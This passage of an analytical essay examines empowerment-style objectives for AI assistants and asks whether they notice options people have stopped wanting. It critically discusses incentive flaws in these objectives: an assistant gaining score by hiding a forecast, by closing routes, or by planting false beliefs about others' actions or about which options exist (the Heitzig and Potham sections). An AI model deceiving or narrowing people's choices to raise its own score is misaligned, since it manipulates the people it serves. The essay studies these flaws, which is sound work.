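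| Case 1: routes closed, and the person stopped wanting to go | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 places |
| Case 2: routes open, but the person no longer thinks of them | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 places |
| Case 3: routes open, and the person considers them and declines | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 places |
| Case 4: the person closed the routes on purpose | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 places |

The lower scores in cases 2 and 3 are a real difference from channel capacity. An assistant now loses one bit if its suggestions lead the person to forget the coast and the city, but it loses the same amount if the person thinks carefully about both places and decides against them. The calculation uses only the person's actions and what follows from them, and these are the same in all four cases.

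The score can't distinguish Sen's two kinds of contented person either. Someone who still values the coast but has learned to be happy at the library behaves like someone who no longer cares about the coast. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it aliasing when different goals produce the same behaviour. In their analysis, watching what happens can reveal at most which behaviour the person followed, however many goals could produce it.

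### When the person stops going before the routes close

The final scores are the same whether or not the person was still using the routes when they closed, but the change at the closure differs. If the person was still using them, the person's effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, as the capacity does, so an assistant that could have prevented the closure had a reason to do so. If the person had already stopped using them, effective empowerment was 1 bit both before and after the closure.

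| What happens | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| All four places are open and in use | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| **The closure comes first** | | |
| The routes close | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The person stops wanting to go | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The routes reopen | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| **The loss of interest comes first** | | |
| The person stops going | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The routes close | 1 bit | 1 bit |
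| The routes reopen | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Once the person has lost interest, reopening the routes earns the assistant nothing in either sequence. An assistant that arrives a year after the landslide has no reason to clear the coast road, because the person would behave the same way with the road open. This is the adapted preference from case 1. The objective detected the loss on the day of the landslide, but no longer detects it when this assistant arrives.

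(The table assumes that the person switches to the library and the market at once. If they keep setting out for the coast and the city, and turn back and spend the day at home, they are at home half the time and in each of the other two places a quarter of the time. Their effective empowerment is then 1.5 bits. It falls to 1 bit only when they give up trying.)

Reopening a road may also revive the person's interest. If they started visiting the coast again, the score would rise, and an assistant that learns by trial and error could discover this. But it would first have to try reopening the road without any evidence from recordings that this would help.

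Few people drop an option completely, and how much its loss lowers their entropic choice depends on how often they still use it. Suppose the person makes a share *q* of their trips to the coast and the city, divided equally, and divides the rest equally between the library and the market. Their entropic choice is $1 + h(q)$ bits, where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. If the routes to the coast and the city then close and the person divides all their trips equally between the library and the market, their entropic choice falls to 1 bit, a loss of $h(q)$ bits.

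| Share of trips to the coast and the city | Loss of entropic choice when both routes close |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 20% | 0.72 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 2% | 0.14 bits |
| 0.2% | 0.02 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits |

The fourth row describes a person who goes to the four places with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. When they lose half the places they can reach, the assistant's score drops by about an eighth, from 1.14 bits to 1 bit. Channel capacity falls by one bit in every row.

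Discrete choice does better here because it falls from four places to two no matter how rare the visits are. But it requires knowing which probabilities are exactly zero. A person who goes to the coast on 1% of days has a 37% chance of not going at all in 100 days, in which case an assistant with 100 days of recordings would leave the coast out of its count.

The answer also depends on how people ignore options. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader picks better options more often but never rules any out, as in the formula behind much preference learning. Under that formula, the leader is 49 times as likely to choose the library as the coast when the difference in their utilities, multiplied by the reliability β, is about 3.9. However large that difference becomes, the coast keeps a tiny probability and still counts toward discrete choice, whereas a place the person never thinks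 of has zero probability. With unlimited recordings, discrete choice could therefore distinguish someone who usually declines the coast from someone who has forgotten it. Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in their two larger games because it required less computation, and that measure gives the coast almost no weight in either case.

### Average influence and greatest influence

Each action gives some distribution over later states, and the person's policy mixes these into an average distribution. A short remark in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* equates the mutual information with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence of any single action's distribution from that average. For an action *a*, this divergence is the score *d*(*a*) from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. If the remark were true of every policy, it would solve much of this problem, because an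 action that leads somewhere very different would count in full, however rarely the person took it.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action. The average equals the maximum only when every action the person uses is equally far from the centre and no unused action is further away. The mixture that achieves the channel capacity meets both conditions. In the unreliable bus example, the two actions had equal scores at the best mixture, but when the person took them equally often, the average was lower than the higher score.

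The gap is much larger for someone who has nearly given up an option. With probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, the distance is 1.03 bits for a trip to the library and 6.64 bits for a trip to the coast. The average is 1.14 bits, while the remark would give 6.64. Ji and colleagues prove the equality only for the optimum.

The earlier paper explains its objective by describing an assistant that enlarges the set of all futures a person's actions could bring about. This description fits channel capacity. Yang and colleagues give a similar reason for maximising effective empowerment, that it should help people achieve as many future states as possible. But if the person has stopped using the coast road, closing it shrinks the set of possible futures without changing their effective empowerment.

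### What the link to reward assumes

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also contains a theorem that connects effective empowerment to what people want. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the effective empowerment that the assistant maximises, β is how reliably the person picks better options, and *e* is Euler's number, about 2.72. $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. The theorem gives a lower bound on this average, so an assistant that achieves high effective empowerment also secures some reward on average across those reward functions, without knowing which one the person has.

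The theorem requires that any state can be reached eventually. It also requires that each reward function divides a fixed total among the states, with every division equally likely, so no state is worth more than another on average. Among the four places, the coast is therefore worth as much as the library when averaged over the people the assistant might meet.

Adapted preferences systematically violate this assumption. If everyone in the valley lost interest in the coast after the landslide, low values for the coast will be typical. The researchers note that a similar argument works for other distributions of rewards if the objective includes a correction for the states people tend to favour. That correction would require information about what people want, which the method was meant to do without. It would also direct the assistant toward the places people still favour, and so away from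 the coast.

The proof is also limited because it bounds effective empowerment from below by how much a person's actions reveal about their reward function. If a person's wants are already settled and known, their actions reveal nothing new, so the lower bound is zero. The theorem is therefore informative about a varied population but provides very little information about a particular person who always goes to the library.

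Ji and colleagues consider an agent that learns a repertoire of behaviours, then picks the best one when it finds out its reward. When rewards vary equally for all states, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between behaviour and later state (measured with natural logarithms). When rewards are uneven, this lower bound is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of rewards in the direction in which they vary least. If the coast has the same fixed value for everyone, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, so the lower bound is also zero.

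They also show that an agent may be able to choose perfectly among any number of places and gain nothing from the choice, because every reward function it could face values those places equally. Even when rewards are evenly spread, a higher score need not mean a higher expected reward. In one of their examples, the agent can always reach either of two destinations from one state, while from another it can aim for any of three and succeed on 77% of attempts. The first state has more mutual information (1 bit against 0.57), but the second gives a higher expected reward once the agent knows its reward function.

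Simulations that make every goal equally likely may also understate the gap between effective empowerment and capacity in practice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states in which a simulated person had eight actions and five equally likely goals. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and a person who pursued their goals rationally generated 0.497 bits of effective empowerment, or 85% of capacity. If the person had dropped three of the five goals, their effective empowerment would have been lower, but their capacity would have stayed the same.

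None of these results would settle the question even if their assumptions held, because they concern reward based on what the person wants now. Someone who has stopped wanting a lost option can still get full reward without it.

### A coding assistant that stops where the text becomes hard to predict

Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to language models in a method they call Empower. Their assistant suggests code, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and keeps typing. The assistant has to learn how much code to write before it returns control to the programmer.

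The method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how likely the real continuation was. It then selects the longest stretch of that continuation that the model still finds sufficiently likely:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}.$$

Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability. The threshold η is in bits. At η = 0.32, a stretch qualifies if the model gave it a probability above 80%. The assistant trains on the selected stretch and learns to stop where it ends.

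Effective empowerment, measured here as the mutual information between what a programmer types next and the future text, can't be larger than the entropy of what they type next. If the next token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well type it for them. The method estimates this entropy from a single example, the text that actually came next, which Ellis and colleagues call a rough approximation.

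The inequality implies that predictable text has low effective empowerment, but not that unpredictable text has high effective empowerment. For example, it may be hard to guess whether a programmer will call a variable `total` or `result`, even though the name makes no difference to the program. If an assistant stops there, it leaves the programmer a decision that hardly matters.

A programmer might always sort lists with the same function. If the model gives that function a probability of 95%, writing it uses 0.07 bits of the threshold, and the assistant writes it. If the programmer used two functions equally often, the choice would use 1 bit, and with η = 0.32 the assistant would stop and leave it to them. As a habit becomes firmer, the assistant makes the choice more often and the programmer has fewer occasions to reconsider it.

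The probability is 95% in all four cases, whatever the reason for the habit. The employer may have blocked the alternative years ago, and the programmer then stopped wanting it. Or the programmer may have forgotten that it exists, tried it and disliked it, or banned it from their own projects after a bad bug.

In the experiments, likelihood was judged by a general model that did not learn about individual users. In a summary for general readers, Ellis and colleagues describe the training text as what the model is "confident every human would write". An unusual personal habit would therefore receive a low likelihood at first, although earlier lines of the same program may reveal it. Habits that most programmers share are predictable from the start, including any they share because an alternative was once unavailable.

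Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that notice when a person's next action is predictable and take it for them. An outings assistant, for example, would book the library for someone who went there on 98 days out of 100. Its behavior would depend heavily on the threshold, η. At η = 4, the value in the user study, a stretch can include three even choices between two options, so the assistant might choose between the library and the market three days in a row before it asked.

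In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One assistant was trained with the Empower method, and the other was the same language model without that training, with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
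|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). The p-value for enjoyment was 0.015, which corresponds to 14 of 18 people in a one-sided test. The study supports the modest conclusion that programmers like an assistant that interrupts and guesses less.

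The method avoids user feedback in training, but the main evidence of its success is that users preferred it. This is weaker evidence that they became more empowered than that they liked the assistant. The two assistants compared were also chosen partly because a pilot group had favoured them. If an assistant gradually narrowed the solutions that programmers considered, and they enjoyed the smoother work, the change would count as an improvement in a study like this. Half an hour with two assistants is also too short for habits to form or fade.

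The simulated tests measured success more objectively. Ellis and colleagues had Gemma, a Google language model, play the programmer on 554 competition problems, and checked whether the finished programs passed every test. Assistants trained with Empower raised the success rate by 192% on average over a baseline trained on the same programs without the likelihood threshold. They also did better on a second measure, which lowered a correct program's score by about 5% for every 100 tokens the programmer wrote and about 1% for every 100 tokens the programmer read.

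Gemma played the programmer in these tests and had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistants were helping the same writer they had learned to predict. This is less of a worry because the results held up when Llama 3.3 played the programmer. But the simulated programmer always had one fixed aim, to solve the problem, so whether the assistant preserves options that a programmer has stopped using remains untested.

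### Unpredictable people score higher

Measures that reward variety in behaviour have trouble with people who know what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information that a person's actions generate into two parts:

$$I(A \to \xi) = I(G; \xi) + I(A \to \xi \mid G).$$

*G* is the person's goal and ξ is the sequence of states that follows. The arrow means that an action counts only for its influence on later states. The first part measures how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal. The second measures variation that the goal does not explain, which can come from experiments, mistakes or coin tosses. It is zero for someone who pursues each goal by a definite plan.

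An assistant can therefore raise the total either by letting people with different goals end up in different places, as its designers intend, or by getting people to act more randomly.

Suppose a person likes the coast in sunshine and the library in rain, and the two kinds of weather are equally likely. If they see a forecast at breakfast, their next action is certain given what they know, so their effective empowerment at that moment, their immediate choice and their entropic choice for the day are all zero. If an assistant hides the forecast, they have to guess, and they go to each place half the time. All three scores rise to 1 bit, but the person ends up in the wrong place on half their outings. Their channel capacity is 1 bit with or without the forecast, because they can reach both places either way.

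(Scoring from the night before would remove part of the problem. Entropic choice for the next day is then 1 bit in both situations, because the weather itself makes the destination uncertain.)

Immediate choice is the most exposed to this problem because it is the entropy of the person's next action. It worked in Franzmeyer and colleagues' games because a predictable leader was usually in trouble. In the apple game, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner. With a partner that acted at random, the leader often had to stand beside an apple and wait, and the average was 19%. A person who goes straight to the library every morning because they love it would get the same low score as someone who is stuck.

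## Measures that ask whether each possible goal could be reached

Someone who loves the library could presumably get to the coast if they wanted to, but someone who is stuck at the library could not. To tell them apart, an assistant has to estimate what each would do if they wanted something else.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) bases a measure of human power on estimates of this kind. Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive much of that measure from axioms. They were inspired by Sen's capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do, not by how satisfied they are.

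### Adding up capabilities

In this framework a goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is at the coast. Goal-attainment capability is the discounted probability that a person would reach a given goal if they had it. For a state *s* and a goal *g*,

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

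where *s′* is the next state and γ is a discount for each step of delay. The calculation starts at the final states and works backwards. Suppose the coast is two buses away, the second bus runs on 80% of days, and on the other days the trip ends at the junction. With γ = 0.99, a person at the junction who wants to go to the coast has a capability of 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. At home, one step earlier, their capability is 0.99 × 0.792, or about 0.784.

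The probability of each next state comes from the assistant's model of how the person would act to pursue each possible goal. The formula has no term for the person's actual goal.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can reach any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so one reliable option is worth more than two unreliable ones. At ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, has a capability of one half for each result and 0 bits of power.

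Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 for its symmetry. If a person fully controls which of *k* outcomes happens, their power is log₂ *k*. If chance alone picks the outcome, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, which is the negative of the first value only when ζ is 2. This symmetry is not evidence about how much people value reliability.

Checking whether each goal can be reached detects a failure that information measures miss. Suppose somebody swaps the signs on the coast bus and the city bus, and the person doesn't notice. If they want each of the four places equally often, they still visit each one equally often, and their effective empowerment stays at 2 bits. But whenever they want the coast they end up in the city, and vice versa. Their capability for both places is zero, so their individual power falls to 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that rearranging which goal leads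 to which outcome doesn't change how much information the outcome gives about the goal, but can reduce every capability to zero.

### Goals the person does not have

Two of the axioms matter most for adapted preferences. The first, coverage, requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so the assistant can't leave the coast out just because this person never goes there. The second, neutrality, makes power depend only on how many goals have each level of capability. Being able to reach the coast therefore counts the same as being able to reach the library, whichever the person prefers.

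In the example of the four places, each place is one goal, and we assume the person would find the route to any place they wanted to visit.

| Situation | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Case 1: routes closed, and the person stopped wanting to go | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Case 2: routes open, but the person no longer thinks of them | 1 bit | 2 bits |
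| Case 3: routes open, and the person considers them and declines | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Case 4: the person closed the routes on purpose | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Like channel capacity, individual power falls by 1 bit when the routes close and rises by 1 bit when they reopen, even if the person lost interest in them years earlier. An assistant that maximises individual power therefore has a reason to clear the coast road even if it arrives after the person's preferences have adapted, whereas one that maximises effective empowerment does not.

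(The figures leave out discounting, which would take about 0.03 bits off every row at γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2. They also leave out the goal of being at home, which coverage would require. Including it would give a person at home 2.32 bits with four routes open and 1.58 bits with two.)

Because these measures are neutral between goals, an assistant that can keep only two routes open has no reason to choose the library and the market over the coast and the city, even for someone who has only ever wanted the first two. Coverage is also a weak requirement, because a single goal of being anywhere at all would satisfy it. Closing roads would then never lower the score.

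Case 4 gets more complicated when the assistant's objective also includes the person's future power. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. They calculate that if the robot gives substantial weight to the future and the person has about 100 attainable goals, the robot should hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million at each step.

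By the same reasoning, an assistant might withhold the travel pass from someone who would gamble away their savings, since having no money would put many other goals out of reach. The person in case 4 does want the pass withheld, but the assistant would base its decision on the estimated damage, not on the person's deliberate choice to give up the pass. It would therefore also withhold the pass from a gambler who badly wanted it back.

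### A locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The person could not open the door. The robot did not know which square the person wanted, so every open square counted as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the system learned how the person would pursue each goal. In the second, it kept that behaviour fixed and trained the robot, whose reward at each step was based on the estimated chance that the person would reach each of the squares. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

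This simulated person wanted something behind the door throughout the experiment. But the robot's reward did not depend on that, so the same design should lead the robot to open the door for someone who had stopped caring what was behind it. Although nobody gave up a goal in this experiment, it is closer to the case of adapted preferences than the earlier experiments with fixed goals, where the assistant's reward could depend on what the person was trying to do.

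### Not knowing the way and not thinking of the place

So far the person has known how to get everywhere. Suppose instead that they know the way to the library and the market, but the buses to the coast and the city leave from the same stop without signs. If they want to visit either place, they have to guess, and they get there half the time. At ζ = 2 their power is log₂(1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼), or 1.32 bits. If they believe that neither bus exists and would stay at home, their power is 1 bit, as if the routes had closed. (Subjective empowerment, which is empowerment computed from the person's own beliefs about what their actions can do, would also fall.)

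In both situations the person has overlooked a way to reach a goal. For example, they might want to go to the coast but not know how to get there. The objective detects this because a person who doesn't know the way is less likely to get there if they try.

Heitzig and Potham show how large the effect can be, using the example of a robot that can do task A or task B. A person wants one of the tasks done and has two buttons to press. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to respecting the labels, a perfectly rational person gets what they want and has 1 bit of power. If the robot has a fixed but secret plan for each button, the person can only guess. In this example, at ζ = 2, having a real choice they don't understand gives the person −1 bit of power, which is less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot did task A without asking.

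An assistant with this objective therefore has a reason to explain how things work. After it clears the coast road, it gains nothing until the person learns that the road is open, so it should tell them. This holds even if the person has no interest in the coast, because the calculation concerns what they would do if they wanted to go there.

In case 2, however, the person knows how to get to the coast. After a year of suggestions for the library and the market, going there never occurs to them. To calculate their capability, the assistant imagines that they want to go to the coast, and a person who wanted to go would look up the bus and catch it. Imagining the goal supplies the thought that is missing, so their capability is 1 and their power stays at 2 bits.

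The same distinction appears in decision theory. Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* models a decision maker who can become aware of new consequences, which correspond to overlooked ends, and of new acts or new links between acts and consequences, which correspond to overlooked means.

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar definition of ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditional analysis holds that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A standard objection is that the person may be unable to try. In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sugar balls while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but the aversion makes him unable to choose it. The conditional analysis therefore wrongly implies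 that he is able to take one.

Capability avoids another objection to the analysis, which is that a good golfer can try an easy putt and miss, yet surely have had the ability to make it. Capability is a probability, so one miss is compatible with a score of 0.95. But Lehrer's objection still applies, because the measure includes psychological limits on pursuing a goal but not on having the goal in the first place.

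One could reply that individual power should measure only what would happen if the person tried, and that forgetting about the coast is a different kind of problem. That seems a reasonable definition of power. Forgetting is also milder than Lehrer's aversion, since one remark from a friend may undo it. But an assistant that maximises only power has no reason to make that remark, and it isn't penalised if its own suggestions caused the forgetting. It might remind the person by accident, because telling someone how to get to the coast also brings the coast to mind.

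Habit complicates the distinction. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling a person as sometimes following a habit and sometimes choosing deliberately. Suppose that on one day in five the person goes to the library or the market out of habit, with equal probability, whatever they meant to do. Their capability is then 0.9 each for the library and the market and 0.8 each for the coast and the city, and their power is 1.54 bits.

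If the assistant described case 2 this way, the score would fall, while in case 3 it would stay at 2 bits. But the person goes to the same places in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from their trips alone which description is right.

### When fewer options score higher

An assistant that maximises channel capacity always gains by adding another distinct outcome. Heitzig and Potham say that one advantage of their objective is that it would not overwhelm people with options. They derive the best value of *k* for a person who chooses one of *k* options, each achieving a different goal.

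Let the option that achieves the person's goal be worth 1 to them, and every other option 0. They choose imperfectly, according to the exponential formula common in preference learning, with reliability β. They pick the right option with probability

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

All *k* goals have the same capability, so

$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 C.$$

Adding an option raises the first term but lowers the second, because there are more wrong options to pick. The two effects balance when

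$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the result is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 4 | 71% | 1.02 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
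| 12 | 40% | 0.95 bits | 3.58 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

A person with these choice errors loses only 0.38 bits when two of their four places close, instead of a full bit. A person with twelve places gains 0.14 bits when six of them close. The objective would count that closure as an improvement, so an assistant that could close the six routes would have a reason to do so. Because of neutrality, the score would be the same whether or not the six included the person's favourites.

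How much this matters depends on how people make mistakes. In the formula, each extra option makes an error more likely, so someone who picks correctly 88% of the time from two options would pick correctly only 7% of the time from a hundred. That might describe someone choosing from a long list of unfamiliar names, but it hardly describes someone looking for a book in a library with a good catalogue.

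Elsewhere in the same paper, Heitzig and Potham use a different error model, in which a person makes mistakes at a fixed rate. If that rate were 10% for any number of options *k*, power would be about log₂ *k* − 0.3 bits, and adding options would always increase it. The case for short menus therefore depends on the choice of error model, and neither paper checks that choice against data from people.

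Even under the exponential formula, removing options is rarely best if the assistant can make choosing easier. With twelve places and β = 2, cutting the list to six raises power from 0.95 to 1.09 bits. Keeping all twelve and raising β to 3, perhaps with clearer descriptions or a search box, raises it to 2.32 bits. An assistant would therefore remove options only if it had no easier way to help.

### Weighting goals by what the person seems to want

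Treating all goals as equally important wastes effort on goals that nobody has. Heitzig and Potham suggest exploring a middle way in which the assistant starts out ignorant of the person's goals, learns about them over time, and weights each goal by how likely it now seems:

$$I_w(s) = \log_2 \sum_g w(g)\, C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Designers could adjust how fast the assistant learns and unlearns to move gradually from a purely empowering system to one that serves the person's apparent goals.

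Learned weights would make the assistant more useful day to day, but they bring back the problem of adapted preferences. Suppose the assistant has learned weights of 0.49 for the library, 0.49 for the market, and 0.01 each for the coast and the city. If the person can reach all four places reliably, the weighted sum is 1. Closing the routes to the coast and the city reduces the sum to 0.98, a loss of 0.03 bits. With equal weights, the loss would be 1 bit.

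Losing goals with a combined weight of *q* lowers the measure by −log₂(1 − *q*) bits. For small *q*, entropic choice falls by more than this if the person makes a share *q* of their trips to those places.

| Weight on the lost goals, or share of trips | Loss with learned weights | Loss of entropic choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 20% | 0.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
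| 2% | 0.03 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A measure based on possible goals can become less sensitive to a fading interest than one based only on where the person goes. This is because a rare goal adds only its own weight to the sum in the first measure, while rare trips add a fair amount to the variety of behaviour captured by the second.

The result is worse when people make mistakes. With β = 2 and all four places on the menu, the person has a 71% chance of picking the one they want. If the assistant removes the coast and the city, that chance rises to 88% when the person wants the library or the market. With equal weights, removing the two places lowers the measure by 0.38 bits, as before, but with the learned weights it raises the measure by 0.59 bits. The assistant would then have a reason to remove the places in which the person was losing interest, which would leave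 the person less opportunity to regain it.

An assistant that knows the coast road is closed would still lower the weight on the coast if it asked a person whose preferences had already adapted, or if the person had stopped going there before the road closed.

Unlearning helps the measure somewhat in detecting the lost options. If the assistant always mixed its learned weights with equal weights in a ratio of four to one, the coast and the city would together keep a weight of 0.116, and a perfectly reliable chooser would lose 0.18 bits when they closed. That is six times the loss without mixing, but less than a fifth of the loss with equal weights. Weights drawn from data about people in general would not depend on this person's wants, though a whole population's preferences can adapt too.

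### False beliefs that raise the score

An assistant can increase a person's chance of success by changing what they believe, and it does not always need to tell the truth. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with two people who each have one goal and choose to cooperate or defect. Each succeeds with probability ¾ if both cooperate and ⅙ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector always succeeds and the other person succeeds with probability ⅓.

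Two people who correctly predict each other will settle on one defecting and the other cooperating. If the robot makes each of them believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, because cooperating against a defector gives a one-third chance of success and defecting gives only one-sixth. Both then succeed three-quarters of the time.

The robot's objective combines everyone's individual power in a way that gives most weight to the people with the least. In the version with the simplest parameters,

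$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person *h*. Under this formula, taking a person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain for one other person who already has 1 bit, which gives bystanders some protection if the assistant counts them. At ζ = 2, the two people's combined score is −3.32 bits when their beliefs are correct and −1.83 bits when both beliefs are false. The robot gains about 1.5 bits by deceiving them.

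Heitzig and Potham warn about this incentive but leave open whether such manipulation is bad, since it happens only when it increases total power. They suggest that penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts would discourage the manipulation.

That penalty would not cover false beliefs about which options exist. If the assistant convinced the person with twelve places to go and β = 2 that six of the routes had closed, they would choose among the other six and succeed 60% of the time. Their score would rise from 0.95 to 1.09 bits, just as if the routes really had closed, while their channel capacity would still be 3.58 bits. In this example, the objective rewards the assistant for making the person overlook open routes, because the benefit of a simpler choice outweighs the loss of six goals.

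Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach, and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings. The 2026 paper is theoretical, so the robot in the grid is the only trained system whose behaviour they have reported. That experiment did not test cases where a person has to choose from a long menu, misunderstands a button, or stops wanting something behind the door.

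The model of what people would do may be the hardest part to test. Someone who has not wanted to visit the coast for ten years has given no recent evidence of how they would get there. If the assistant assumes that they would head for the library as usual, their capability for the coast is zero, and reopening the road appears to achieve nothing. If it assumes that they would easily find their way, it records 2 bits as soon as the road opens and finds no benefit in telling them about the new timetable. Heitzig and Potham worry about this second error, which they call "wishful thinking". A convenient but inaccurate model of people lets the assistant report that they have power they could not use.

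## Options that stay open but are no longer considered

In case 2, the person could go to the coast tomorrow. They never think of it, because their assistant has spent a year suggesting other places.

The person's channel capacity stays at 2 bits because it includes actions they never think of. Their effective empowerment falls to 1 bit, but it also falls to 1 bit in case 3, where the person considers the coast and declines. Effective empowerment therefore can't be used to tell who needs reminding.

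### The attention filter

Under revealed preference, someone who goes to the library when the coast is open is assumed to prefer the library. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this inference only holds if the person considered the coast. Their example is someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. Her choice does not show that she prefers that item to the ones on later pages, which she never saw.

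Their model describes a person by a ranking of all the options and a rule Γ. From any set *S* of available options, the rule selects the part Γ(*S*) that the person considers, which is the consideration set. The person then takes the highest-ranked option in it. With no restriction on Γ, the model could explain any behaviour at all, since one could always claim that the person ignored everything except what they picked. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore require that

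$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus \{x\}) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S).$$

An attention filter is a rule for forming consideration sets under which removing an option that the person did not consider leaves the consideration set unchanged.

The condition fits people who overlook options for different reasons. A computer buyer who has never heard of a model, and doesn't suspect that she is missing one, will not notice when the shop stops selling it. Another buyer knows about every model but examines only a few, because examining them takes time. If a model she skipped sells out, she has no reason to change which ones she examines, because she could have made that change before. The condition can fail, for example, on a crowded shelf, where removing one unnoticed jar may make its neighbour easier to spot.

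In case 2, the consideration set contains only the library and the market. If a landslide now closes the coast road, the set does not change, so neither the person nor a behaviour-based objective detects the closure. The person makes the same choices, and every score that an assistant computes from those choices stays the same.

An observer can sometimes work out what a person considered from how their choices change when options disappear. Suppose someone chooses *x*, but chooses something else when another option, *y*, is removed. Their consideration set must have changed, so *y* must have been in it. They picked *x* while considering *y*, so they prefer *x* to *y*.

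Suppose an outings app shows a person the first two open places from a fixed list: market, library, coast, city. The person considers only those two. They like the city best, then the coast, the library, and the market.

| Open places | Places the app shows | The person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Market, library | Library |
| Library, coast, city | Library, coast | Coast |
| Coast, city | Coast, city | City |

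An observer who sees only which places are open and where the person goes can still infer some of what the person considers and prefers. In the last row, closing the library moved the choice from the coast to the city. The person must therefore have been considering the library in the row above, and must prefer the coast to it. Yet when all four places are open they go to the library, so they cannot be considering the coast on those days.

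The evidence came from closing the library, which the person was considering. Closing the coast on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing. The method also needs choices that no single ranking could explain. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that when a person's choices are consistent, an observer cannot know whether the person considered every option or only the one they chose. If someone goes to the library and the market every week with every route open, the record fits case 2 and case 3 equally well.

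### Options that come to mind some of the time

People rarely forget a place entirely, but they may think of it only on some occasions. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) lets the consideration set vary from one occasion to the next, and it includes an earlier model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which each option has a fixed probability of attracting attention. Suppose one person thinks of the coast on one day in ten and always goes when they do, while another thinks of it every day but wants to go on only one day in ten. Both go on 10% of days and have the same effective empowerment, but with a daily reminder the first person would go every day, while the second would go no more often than before.

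Thinking of one place can also bring another to mind. Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, add such links to Manzini and Mariotti's model. In their theory, an option that people can see but cannot choose, such as a sold-out product still on display, can also bring another option to mind.

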